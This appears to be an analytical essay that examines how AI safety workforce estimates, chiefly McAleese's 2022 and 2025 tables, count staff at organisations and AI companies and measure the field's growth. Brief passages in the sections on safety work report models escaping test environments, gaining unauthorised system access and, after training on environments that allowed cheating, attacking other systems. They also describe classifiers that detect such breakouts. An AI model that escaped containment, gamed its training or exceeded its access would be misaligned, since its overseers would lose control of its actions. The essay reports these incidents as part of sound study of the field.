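McAleese limited his 2022 table to research on existential risk, while the 2025 table also includes advocacy. In 2022, Mauricio objected that the Future of Life Institute did more policy work and field-building than research, and the table's estimate for it went down to 4. The 2025 table lists the institute under advocacy, with 10 FTE.

The Centre for the Governance of AI would most easily meet the old definition, since McAleese had already accepted it as a research group in 2022. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, would meet the requirement on subject but not the one on research. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, an American institute known for its work on corporate power and the social effects of AI, do research, but most of it is about other problems.

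McAleese's estimate of 10 FTE for the China AI Safety and Development Association should probably be zero. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, the association has no staff and almost no budget. It is a network through which existing Chinese institutions and experts take part in international discussions and advise their government. These people do work on AI governance, but other institutions employ them, so giving the association a separate row risks counting them twice.

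A rough correction applies Sean's estimate of a quarter to the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, and counts 40 people for the AI Office and none for the Chinese association. This lowers the total from 489 to about 430. Leaving out the nine advocacy rows as well lowers it to about 350. Nobody has checked whether a quarter is right for AI Now. All the other rows are unchanged, including 20 for CSET, though Mauricio thought even 10 was too many. The correction also doesn't add organisations that McAleese missed.

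Whether to include advocacy workers depends on the purpose of the count. An estimate of how much governance research exists should exclude campaigners, but a measure of neglectedness should include them, because campaigning for safety rules is as much an attempt to reduce the risk as writing a paper that proposes them.

### Researchers and advocates in the United States

Jason Green-Lowe, who worked at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made a separate count for *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of forum posts. He found 202.5 FTE in the United States doing research on AI governance and 55.75 FTE trying to persuade politicians to act on it, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

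Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research, and people in government relations, communications and engagement as advocacy. He split managers' time between the two, and divided support staff in proportion to how much of each their organisation did. Under Hilton's rules, support staff would have counted as complementary roles.

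He included people who seemed to favour some form of active AI governance, even if they wouldn't say they worked on AI safety. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most students, professors with no tie to a policy or advocacy group, and organisations devoted to recruiting, fundraising or conferences. He counted anyone who seemed to work on AI governance only part of the time as half a person. He described his decisions about who worked on the subject as snap judgments.

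Two of his exclusions affect the ratio of researchers to advocates. He omitted Epoch AI's 22 staff because they mostly forecast AI progress rather than study how to govern it. Adding them as researchers raises the ratio to 4.0. He also omitted the 10 people at his own organisation, which had lost its bids for funding from most of the field's big donors and expected to lose its staff. Adding them all as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1.

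Some researchers also brief politicians. Even when Green-Lowe assumed that all researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates, the ratio was almost three to one. Like Leech's discount for academics, this adjustment mixes a count of people with a judgment of how useful they are.

He had a stake in the result because he was arguing that donors should move money from research to advocacy. He reasoned that governance research changes nothing until someone takes it to a politician, so it makes little sense for researchers to outnumber the advocates they support. One reader replied that research still mattered a great deal because nobody yet had good enough answers. Their disagreement is about the right ratio of researchers to advocates and doesn't affect the count.

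A bigger weakness is that Green-Lowe didn't publish his list, though he offered to show it to people with a specific concern about his method. He explained that many AI policy organisations value discretion. Some that seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests, and others want to avoid attacks from politicians. An outsider who relies on websites will therefore miss some people at broad institutes who work on safety and count others who don't.

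The border between governance and technical work is also uncertain. Green-Lowe left governance researchers based in Britain out of his American total, but gave as examples 32 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, 20 at Apollo Research and 12 at the Center on Long-Term Risk. McAleese counts 40, 19 and 5 at the same organisations. He lists Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as technical. Moving it to the non-technical table would change his totals from 604 technical and 489 non-technical FTE to 585 and 508. McAleese lists Epoch AI in both tables, with 5 FTE in one and 20 in the other. The combined 25 is three more than the 22 staff Green-Lowe had found a few months earlier.

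Green-Lowe counts about 258 FTE in the United States alone, more than half of McAleese's 489 for the whole world. Roughly 150 to 180 of McAleese's total are at organisations based in the United States, excluding Epoch AI and government staff. Part of the gap exists because Green-Lowe includes support staff and people who don't think of themselves as working on safety. But McAleese's list also omits some organisations. One is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* puts its staff at 34, which would make it the third-largest row in McAleese's table.

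## Counting safety staff inside AI companies

McAleese's technical tables include his estimates of safety staff, in full-time equivalents (FTE), at four companies that build large general-purpose AI models.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| Meta | – | 5 |
| Companies together | 55 | 90 |
| Whole technical table | 277 | 604 |
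| Companies' share | 20% | 15% |

The companies' combined figure rose by 64 percent, but their share of the technical total fell because the rest of the table more than doubled, from 222 to 514 FTE. The 2022 table includes 80 people in an "Other" row that the 2025 table doesn't have. Without them, the companies' 2022 share would have been 28 percent and the fall would be larger.

The non-technical tables for 2022 and 2025 each add 10 FTE for OpenAI and 10 for DeepMind, although the total for non-technical work rose from 86 to 489. In 2022, McAleese had low confidence in both company figures and gave each a range of 1 to 20. Neither table has a row for policy staff at Anthropic, which a reader named Sean also noticed.

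### Inferring staff from published work

One reader was surprised that the 2025 table had so few people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and asked how McAleese had reached the figures. He replied that one approach was to estimate full-time-equivalent staff from a company's research agenda and outputs. He included teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He knew of "a few teams like that" at the two companies, and accepted that he might have underestimated their safety staff because both companies had grown quickly.

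Estimating staff from paper counts works only if teams publish about the same amount per person. A February 2025 hiring notice by Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, gives reason to doubt this. He wrote that his company and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of papers on AGI safety over the previous two years, though Anthropic "likely has a substantially larger safety team". He also wrote that OpenAI had published fewer papers, although its team was probably about the size of his own before people started to leave OpenAI. Estimates based on paper counts would therefore have underestimated the size of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams relative to Google DeepMind's.

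Shah was defending his team against the charge that bureaucracy made it unproductive, so a large rival team with the same output helped his argument. He also called the comparison a "very dumb baseline". But he worked in the same field as the people he was counting, and McAleese's method would not have revealed the difference he described.

Companies also leave a lot of safety work unpublished. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that most of their team's effort on debate research had gone into experiments it hadn't yet published. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the flaws. Most of the team's work on developing mitigations, which limit what a dangerous model can do, was also unpublished.

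Counting paper authors can make the estimate too high. About ten members of the Google DeepMind team did substantial mentoring outside the company, and in the year before the hiring notice they supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Some of these researchers were probably in training programmes such as MATS. A count of authors on DeepMind-associated papers could include them as company staff, and a count of trainees could then include them again.

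As McAleese acknowledged, counting whole teams also misses staff who only sometimes work on safety. For example, 200 engineers who each spent a tenth of their time on it would equal 20 full-time staff, more than his total for OpenAI.

### What staff and former staff have said

Google DeepMind's team has said the most about its size. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described it as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk and reported that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 up to publication. When a reader asked for a headcount, the author who had calculated the growth rates replied that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on the safety of present-day systems and on robustness to attack.

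At the two growth rates combined, the team nearly doubled (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). Dividing the range by 1.9 gives about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, so McAleese's 20 for September 2022 looks plausible. His 30 for September 2025 looks too low, because it is at the bottom of a range that was already a year old and the team had been recruiting since then. Another reader told McAleese, without giving a source, that the team had "40+ people now". That figure fits the team's own account better than 30 does.

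The team published an update and a hiring notice in July 2026, but neither gives the team's size. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) distinguish the team from the rest of Google DeepMind by its focus on more severe harms from more advanced AI. A current headcount of the team would cover less of the company's safety work than a headcount from 2024, because some of that work has moved to other teams.

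The earliest of these figures for OpenAI comes from Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was set up to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. In July 2023, soon after it started, Leike said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team had "about 20-ish people right now" and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to exceed 100 within the four years that OpenAI had set for the project.

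In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The figure of 30 matches Leike's forecast, but Leike was describing one team, while Kokotajlo apparently meant everyone at the company who worked on AGI safety.

Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI who had left four months earlier, and OpenAI gave no number in its reply. Goldman names eight of the people who left, as well as Sutskever and Leike, so outsiders can check as many as ten of the 14 departures, but not the original 30 or the remaining 16.

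OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike resigned. A count by team name would have fallen from about 30 people to none, although some members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Kokotajlo's figures don't seem to include staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. But by October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which seems to include losses from both groups.

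McAleese's estimate of 15 for OpenAI in 2025 is very close to Kokotajlo's 16, but it could be too low because it doesn't account for any hiring in the year between them. McAleese's estimate of 20 for September 2022 is also close to Leike's count ten months later, though some of the people Leike counted may have joined in between.

Several of those who left went to Anthropic. Leike, who had worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, now co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his MATS profile. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also joined in 2024. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the eight people Goldman names, was publishing safety research at Anthropic by 2026. These moves lower one company's figure and raise another's, but don't change the size of the field. Someone who combined lists from different years could count Leike three times, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

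Less information is available to compare with McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic. Shah's remark that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than Google DeepMind's fits McAleese's figures of 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. But if Google DeepMind had more than 40 people, Anthropic probably had well over 40. Shah was guessing about a competitor, and he didn't say whether he included interpretability researchers, who are central to McAleese's figure.

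Errors of this size could reverse the fall in the companies' share. Another 38 FTE across the four companies would bring it back to 20 percent. If Google DeepMind had 40 people instead of 30, Anthropic would need 68 instead of 40 to make up the rest. Nobody has shown that Anthropic had 68, but the evidence for 40 is too weak to rule that out. We therefore can't tell from the published rows whether safety research moved away from the companies between 2022 and 2025.

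### Which jobs count as safety work

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap divides the company's main goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says that many of them require people from many departments. McAleese's figure for Anthropic covers alignment and interpretability, and probably little else.

Alignment research is the easiest work to classify when it concerns future systems. Google DeepMind's team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, the company's family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team has since changed its approach, and Shah and Farquhar describe a new area, Deep Alignment, whose researchers work closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into the finished models. A rule that counts whole teams would include the safety researcher on such a project but not the Gemini engineer, even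 if both spend the same months on the same change.

McAleese counts interpretability teams in full, but their work has also moved closer to products. Google DeepMind's team used to focus on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts people can recognise. After mostly negative results on practical tasks, the team shifted most of its effort to other topics. Its researchers have since helped install probes in Gemini that check its internal activity for signs of misuse. McAleese might not count someone who did the same work on an abuse-prevention team.

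Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or avoid being monitored. McAleese counts organisations that specialise in evaluations, so a consistent count would include people who do this work at companies. When Google's framework for severe risks first appeared in 2024, the company's AGI safety team did much of the work under it. By 2026, the work was "spread across a huge number of teams", and teams outside the safety group had written the evaluations for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Many people on those teams presumably have other duties too, so they are the kind of part-time contributors McAleese said he was missing.

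Safeguards are measures to stop people using a model for dangerous purposes. Under Hilton's rules for 80,000 Hours, an engineer who builds a filter against requests for help with biological weapons would probably count but one who builds a filter against fraud wouldn't, though the same engineer may do both. Some monitoring is aimed at the model instead of the user. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026). This is close to AI control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do. McAleese counts ten people at Redwood Research for work on AI control.

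Security staff protect the models from theft and sabotage. Stolen models could be dangerous, but the same precautions also protect ordinary business data. For instance, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold either its models or its customers' data. Records of working hours could not show how much of that job was for existential risk. McAleese's 2025 table includes small AI security companies, so it is hard to justify leaving out people who protect the most capable models at the companies that make them.

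Counting the people who train models to follow instructions as safety staff could raise the total more than adding any other group. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and MATS lists ChatGPT among the projects Leike was involved in at OpenAI. Leike told AXRP that RLHF had also made models much more commercially valuable, which gave companies a reason to pay for this kind of research. When Shah compared Google's spending on AGI safety with that of a charitable funder, he left out the teams improving RLHF and robustness, even though he thought their research was clearly relevant. Counting everyone who trains a company's models to behave well would include many people whose main aim is a better product.

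Counts limited to safety researchers probably leave out engineers whose work may prevent serious misbehaviour, such as those who repair faulty coding exercises used in training. Models learn by trial and error in simulated tasks called training environments, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also trained an experimental model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

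### The 150 engineers at Anthropic

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved "roughly 150 product engineers" to security, reliability and privacy. Its security team had begun a company-wide effort in early April because the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left their work on training new models to help with safeguards and security, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

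The 150 engineers outnumber all the safety staff that McAleese counted at the four companies the year before. A narrow rule would still exclude most of them, because keeping a service running and protecting customers' privacy aren't attempts to reduce existential risk, and removing old infrastructure isn't safety research. A broader rule might include those who made the models harder to steal. Anthropic doesn't say how the 150 were divided among the three areas, so outsiders can't tell how many people that would add.

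The move was also temporary. Each team could return to its previous work once it met set conditions, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 people spent three months on the effort, they contributed about 38 FTE over the year, close to McAleese's estimate of 40 for the company's entire technical safety staff. A count of safety staff in May could have been more than 100 higher than one in September, even if nobody had joined or left the company.

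### Safety research by AI agents

Human headcount may also become a poorer measure of effort as AI agents do more of the research. Leike told AXRP in 2023 that his team's real growth would come from adding "millions of virtual people". In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave five agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten known faults in small models, such as deception. The agents proposed and tested training methods, building on one another's results. Experienced safety researchers had suggested methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing used for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers had at most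 eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Existing tests can also measure these faults. In research that is harder to check, both people and agents could miss serious errors, as Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. An hour of an agent's time therefore has no fixed value in human FTE. But five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person. A staff page would leave this work out, while an estimate based on published research could wrongly count it as the work of extra people.

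## How much of the rise is growth and how much is wider counting

Published totals rose from fewer than 100 people in 2017 to a few thousand by 2026, but the counting rules also changed. The table compares the main estimates. "Adjacent academics" are university researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety.

| Estimate | Total | Unit | Risks covered | Trainees | Support staff | Adjacent academics | Company staff |
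|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, 2017 | Under 100 | People | Loss of control | Not stated | Unclear | No | Not stated |
| Hilton, 2022 | 300 | FTE | Existential | No | No | No | Yes |
| McAleese, September 2022 | 400 | FTE | Existential | Yes | Mostly no | Few | Yes |
| Hilton, December 2022 | 400 | FTE | Existential | Partly | Separate (800) | Partly | Yes |
| McAleese, September 2025 | 1,100 | FTE | Existential, misuse, some wider governance | Unclear | Unclear | Few | Yes |
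| 80,000 Hours, 2025–26 | A few thousand | People | All major AI risks | Not stated | Not stated | Probably | Not stated |

"Partly" in Hilton's second row means that his own rules excluded these people but the estimates he borrowed included some of them.

No two of these estimates from different years follow the same counting rules, so dividing one total by another doesn't give a growth rate. McAleese's two estimates, made three years apart, come closest to being comparable. For both, he listed organisations and guessed the number of full-time equivalents (FTE) at each. He also published both lists in full, so their entries can be matched.

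### Matching McAleese's two lists

Before rounding, McAleese's totals are 363 FTE for 2022 and 1,093 for 2025, a rise of 730. He didn't break down the rise. The table below splits his 2025 total according to whether each organisation had a row in the corresponding 2022 table and, if not, whether it existed by then.

| Organisations | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in 2022: size then | 197 | 76 | 273 |
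| Listed in 2022: size in 2025 | 223 | 166 | 389 |
| Existed by 2022 but had no row | 143 | 128 | 271 |
| Started after 2022 | 238 | 195 | 433 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

The technical organisations on the 2022 list grew very little. Four of the 21, with 30 FTE between them, were no longer active or listed in 2025. Of the other 17, Anthropic went from 15 to 40, Apart Research from 4 to 30, and the remaining 15 from 148 to 153 in total. Even this small increase is uncertain because Apart's 30 may include volunteers and McAleese's figures for the companies are probably too low.

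The staff count for the non-technical organisations on the 2022 list more than doubled, from 76 to 166. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Leverhulme Centre and Epoch AI account for about three-quarters of the increase. Most of the Leverhulme Centre's increase came from counting more of its existing staff.

The 271 FTE at older organisations are the clearest sign of wider counting. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for example, dates from 2018 and has 20 FTE in the 2025 table, but it wasn't listed in 2022. The AI Now Institute dates from 2017 and has 15 FTE. These organisations were already in the field in 2022, although they may have hired people since.

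Some of the people at these organisations were already in the 2022 total. McAleese's "Other" rows included 90 people that year, among them trainees at MATS, which now has its own row of 20. Another 10 of the 271 FTE are at Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, which each appeared in one of the two tables in 2022 and now appear in both.

The change in coverage explains at most a quarter of the rise. That limit assumes the older organisations were already at their present size in 2022, in which case including them then would have added 271 FTE. The 2025 list also drops the 90 people in "Other", which reduces the net effect to 181 FTE. If the older organisations instead grew at the same rate as those on the corresponding 2022 list, they had about 185 FTE in 2022, and the net effect is about 95 FTE, or 13 percent of the rise.

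Wider definitions also added people in other rows. Six advocacy groups that started after 2022 have 46 FTE, and three new security companies have 12. The corrections suggested earlier for the Leverhulme Centre, the European AI Office and the China AI Safety and Development Association remove another 39. Treating all 97 as wider counting increases its share of the rise to between 26 and 38 percent.

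Most of the rise therefore looks like growth. Under the assumptions that give wider counting the largest role, it explains about half the rise in non-technical work and less than a quarter of the rise in technical work.

Founding dates make this division inexact, because an organisation listed as new can have staff who already worked in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000, but the 2025 table lists its five advocacy staff under a founding date of 2024, the year McAleese gives for the end of its technical research. Apollo Research grew out of the MATS programme, so some of its early staff may have been among the trainees in "Other". The 433 FTE at new organisations include people like these, who changed employers or jobs within the field.

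Dropping the "Other" category creates an error in the opposite direction. McAleese counted independent researchers in 2022 but almost none in 2025, so the rise excludes any growth in their number. It also excludes trainees who don't appear under a listed programme.

Every row is also a guess. For example, using Plaut's figure of 18 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead of McAleese's 10 would raise the 2025 total for previously listed technical organisations from 223 to 231, making their growth almost a third larger than the table shows.

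### Four ways to calculate a growth rate

McAleese's lists can support very different growth rates. In the table below, "similar coverage" means adding the older organisations to the 2022 list and leaving out "Other". The lower rate applies if those organisations were already at their present size in 2022, and the higher rate applies if they grew as fast as the organisations he had listed.

| Comparison | Technical, per year | Non-technical, per year |
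|---|---|---|
| The two published totals, 2022–2025 | 30% | 78% |
| Similar coverage, 2022–2025 | 21–23% | 34–54% |
| Only organisations on both lists' coverage in 2022 | 4% | 30% |
| Rates McAleese published in 2025, for 2010–2025 | 21% | About 30% |

The third row follows the organisations McAleese listed in 2022, including those that later closed. It measures how much established organisations grew, so it leaves out the start-ups that account for much of the field's growth.

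The published technical rate of 21 percent is lower than the 30 percent from the two totals mainly because of how McAleese estimated earlier staff numbers. He had no figures for most earlier years, so his 2025 model uses each organisation's present size for every year since it started. Anthropic, for instance, has 40 FTE in the model from 2021 onwards, although McAleese had counted only 15 there in 2022.

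Applying this rule to the whole 2025 table gives 386 technical FTE in 2022, compared with the 277 he counted at the time. Growing from 386 to 604 in 2025 takes an increase of 16 percent a year. The published rate of 21 percent comes from a curve fitted to the full period since 2010, which includes years of faster growth.

The same rule changes the non-technical figures more. It gives 294 FTE in 2022, compared with 86 in the table he published that year. Growth from 2022 to 2025 is then 18 percent a year instead of 78 percent.

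McAleese's published rate of about 30 percent for non-technical work has a further problem. He attributes it to a linear model, but a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time. The figure does match the average compound growth between the first and last years:

10 FTE × 1.30¹⁵ ≈ 510 FTE

This is close to the 489 in the table. But the 10 FTE in 2010 are all at DeepMind, because the model applies the company's present number of governance staff to every year since it started. Measured from 2016, when the model's total is 84 FTE, the growth rate is 22 percent.

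McAleese's 2022 model made the opposite assumption, that each organisation grew in a straight line from nothing. Applying this to the 2025 technical list gives about 130 FTE in 2022 and growth of roughly 65 percent a year since. The 2022 figure must be too low, because he counted 197 FTE at named organisations that year. The same list and founding dates can therefore give annual growth of 16 or 65 percent, depending on the assumption about hiring.

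The choice of growth rate affects comparisons with the rest of AI. One reader noted that 21 percent was lower than the growth of AI capabilities research, which the reader put at 30 to 40 percent a year. The reader based this estimate on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and on the number of machine learning papers roughly doubling every two years. Technical safety would be falling behind if it grew at 21 percent, but keeping up with the lower end of that estimate at 30 percent. The rate for similar coverage, 21 to 23 percent, supports the reader's concern, although neither comparison includes people who work on safety outside the listed organisations.

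The same reader thought governance was growing even more slowly than technical safety, including in the previous three years. McAleese's two counts suggest that governance grew faster, as do the growth rates for similar coverage. The reader was responding to a post whose graphs used the model's inflated past values, which understate growth more for non-technical work than for technical work.

Another reader thought the technical curve was beginning to level off in 2025. In the table, organisations that started in 2023 have 136 FTE, those from 2024 have 83 and those from 2025 have only 24. McAleese answered that it was still September, so the list didn't include every organisation that would start that year. Young organisations are also smaller and harder to find, so the most recent years will tend to have low totals in any list of this kind.

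### Why the past values went up

A reader named Daniel, who remembered the field in 2015, thought the model's figure of about 50 people for that year was too high. He would have guessed that at most 30 were then doing what he considered research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and gave DeepMind as an example, since the model counted 30 people there from 2010.

The table's rows add up to 56 FTE for 2015, and DeepMind's 30 are more than half of that. The upper end of the 2017 survey's estimate for the company is four, and using that figure instead lowers the total to 30, the most that Daniel would have guessed.

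Another commenter noted that McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in his 2022 model to more than 100 in his 2025 model. The commenter suggested that each time McAleese updated his list, he noticed people who had already been working on safety for years. If so, the latest list would be missing such people too. From the size of past revisions, the commenter estimated that the present field was 50 to 100 percent larger than McAleese's count. For technical work, that would mean about 900 to 1,200 FTE instead of 604.

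McAleese accepted that he had added organisations, which would raise many of the past estimates. He also pointed to the change of model, which gives organisations their present size in every year and so raises the early figures even if the list stays the same.

The change of model can explain almost all of the revision for 2016. The old list of organisations and the old straight-line formula give about 25 researchers for that year, while the new list and the new rule give 108. Applying the old formula to the new list gives about 26. The wider list made almost no difference that far back because most of the organisations that McAleese added started after 2016 or had only just started.

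The commenter's idea still makes sense, but the 2022 count is a better test of it because McAleese estimated actual staff numbers that year. The 2025 list includes 143 technical FTE at organisations that existed by 2022 and had no row in the technical table. If all 143 were already at those organisations in 2022 and none were in "Other", he undercounted the field by 52 percent. If "Other" covered 80 of them, the undercount was 23 percent. It was smaller still if those organisations have grown since.

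These revisions therefore suggest an undercount at or below the bottom of the commenter's range. They can't reveal people missing from both lists, such as academics with no connection to a safety organisation. If thousands of people work on misalignment, as Todd believes, the undercount would have to be larger than the commenter proposed, unless many of those people work on it part-time.

### Testing the 2022 forecast

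In McAleese's 2022 model, the number of technical researchers grew by 28 percent a year. When he checked the model in 2025, it gave 484 full-time equivalents for that year, while he had counted 604. He reported an error of about 20 percent.

The count of 604 FTE is 25 percent above the forecast, which looks like a good result for a simple extrapolation. The 604 includes 143 FTE at older organisations that weren't in the data behind the forecast. Without them, the count is 461, which is 5 percent below the forecast.

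The comparison is still unfair after removing the older organisations. The old model's total for 2022 included 50 researchers from the Alignment Forum, about a fifth of the total, and the 2025 list has no equivalent category. Reducing the forecast by a fifth gives about 380, which puts the count of 461 well above it again. The result depends on which mismatch one corrects, so the test can't show whether the field grew faster or slower than McAleese expected.

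The forecast also depends on the starting point. Growth of 28 percent a year from the 277 researchers in McAleese's main 2022 table would give 581 in 2025, within 4 percent of his later count. The slower rise he predicted in the conclusion of the same post would give about 470. All these forecasts come from that one post, and each is within about a quarter of his later count.

His 2024 comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* included a calculation for the whole field. Extending it to September 2025 gives about 840 people, compared with his count of 1,093. Most of the difference comes from non-technical work, which the original model didn't cover and where most of the wider counting occurred.

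His forecast for the number of organisations was less accurate. He expected the number of technical organisations to grow by 14 percent a year from about 20 in 2022, which would give about 30 in 2025 and 40 by the end of the decade. The 2025 table lists 66 active ones. Even without the 20 that existed by 2022 but were missing from that year's table, there are 46, more than he expected for 2030. A more thorough search for small groups may explain some of the difference, but 29 of the 66 started after he made the forecast.

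The average technical organisation had about nine FTE in both years, and McAleese's lists suggest that most of the new technical jobs were at new organisations. The 2022 model was instead based on the assumption that existing groups would keep adding researchers at a steady rate.

### Growth under a fixed definition

A researcher counting conference papers can apply the same definition to every year, which avoids one weakness of the staff lists. Silva's figures imply that safety's share of accepted papers grew by an average of about 67 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, not counting the growth of the conferences themselves.

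Even under a fixed definition, the count can rise because researchers change what they study. Silva's safety category leaves out narrow systems, so someone who tested image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 could be counted only in the later year, despite doing much the same job. Some of the measured growth probably came from existing researchers who switched to the newer models.

Another project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three of the largest machine learning conferences since 2019. It found 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, more than 15 times as many. The conferences accepted about two and a half times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2022, and the share on safety rose from 1 percent to 6.1 percent. McAleese's technical total only slightly more than doubled over the same period.

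The project also checked which papers had links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could examine. The 2019 sample is tiny, and the check missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, but neither problem is large enough to explain why so few of the 2026 papers had a link.

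Most of the recent growth in safety papers therefore seems to have come from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese set out to list. This fits his suspicion in 2024 that academia was growing faster than the new organisations. His lists may overstate growth by adding older organisations, but they may also miss many new researchers at universities. Paper counts can't show how many FTEs those researchers would add.
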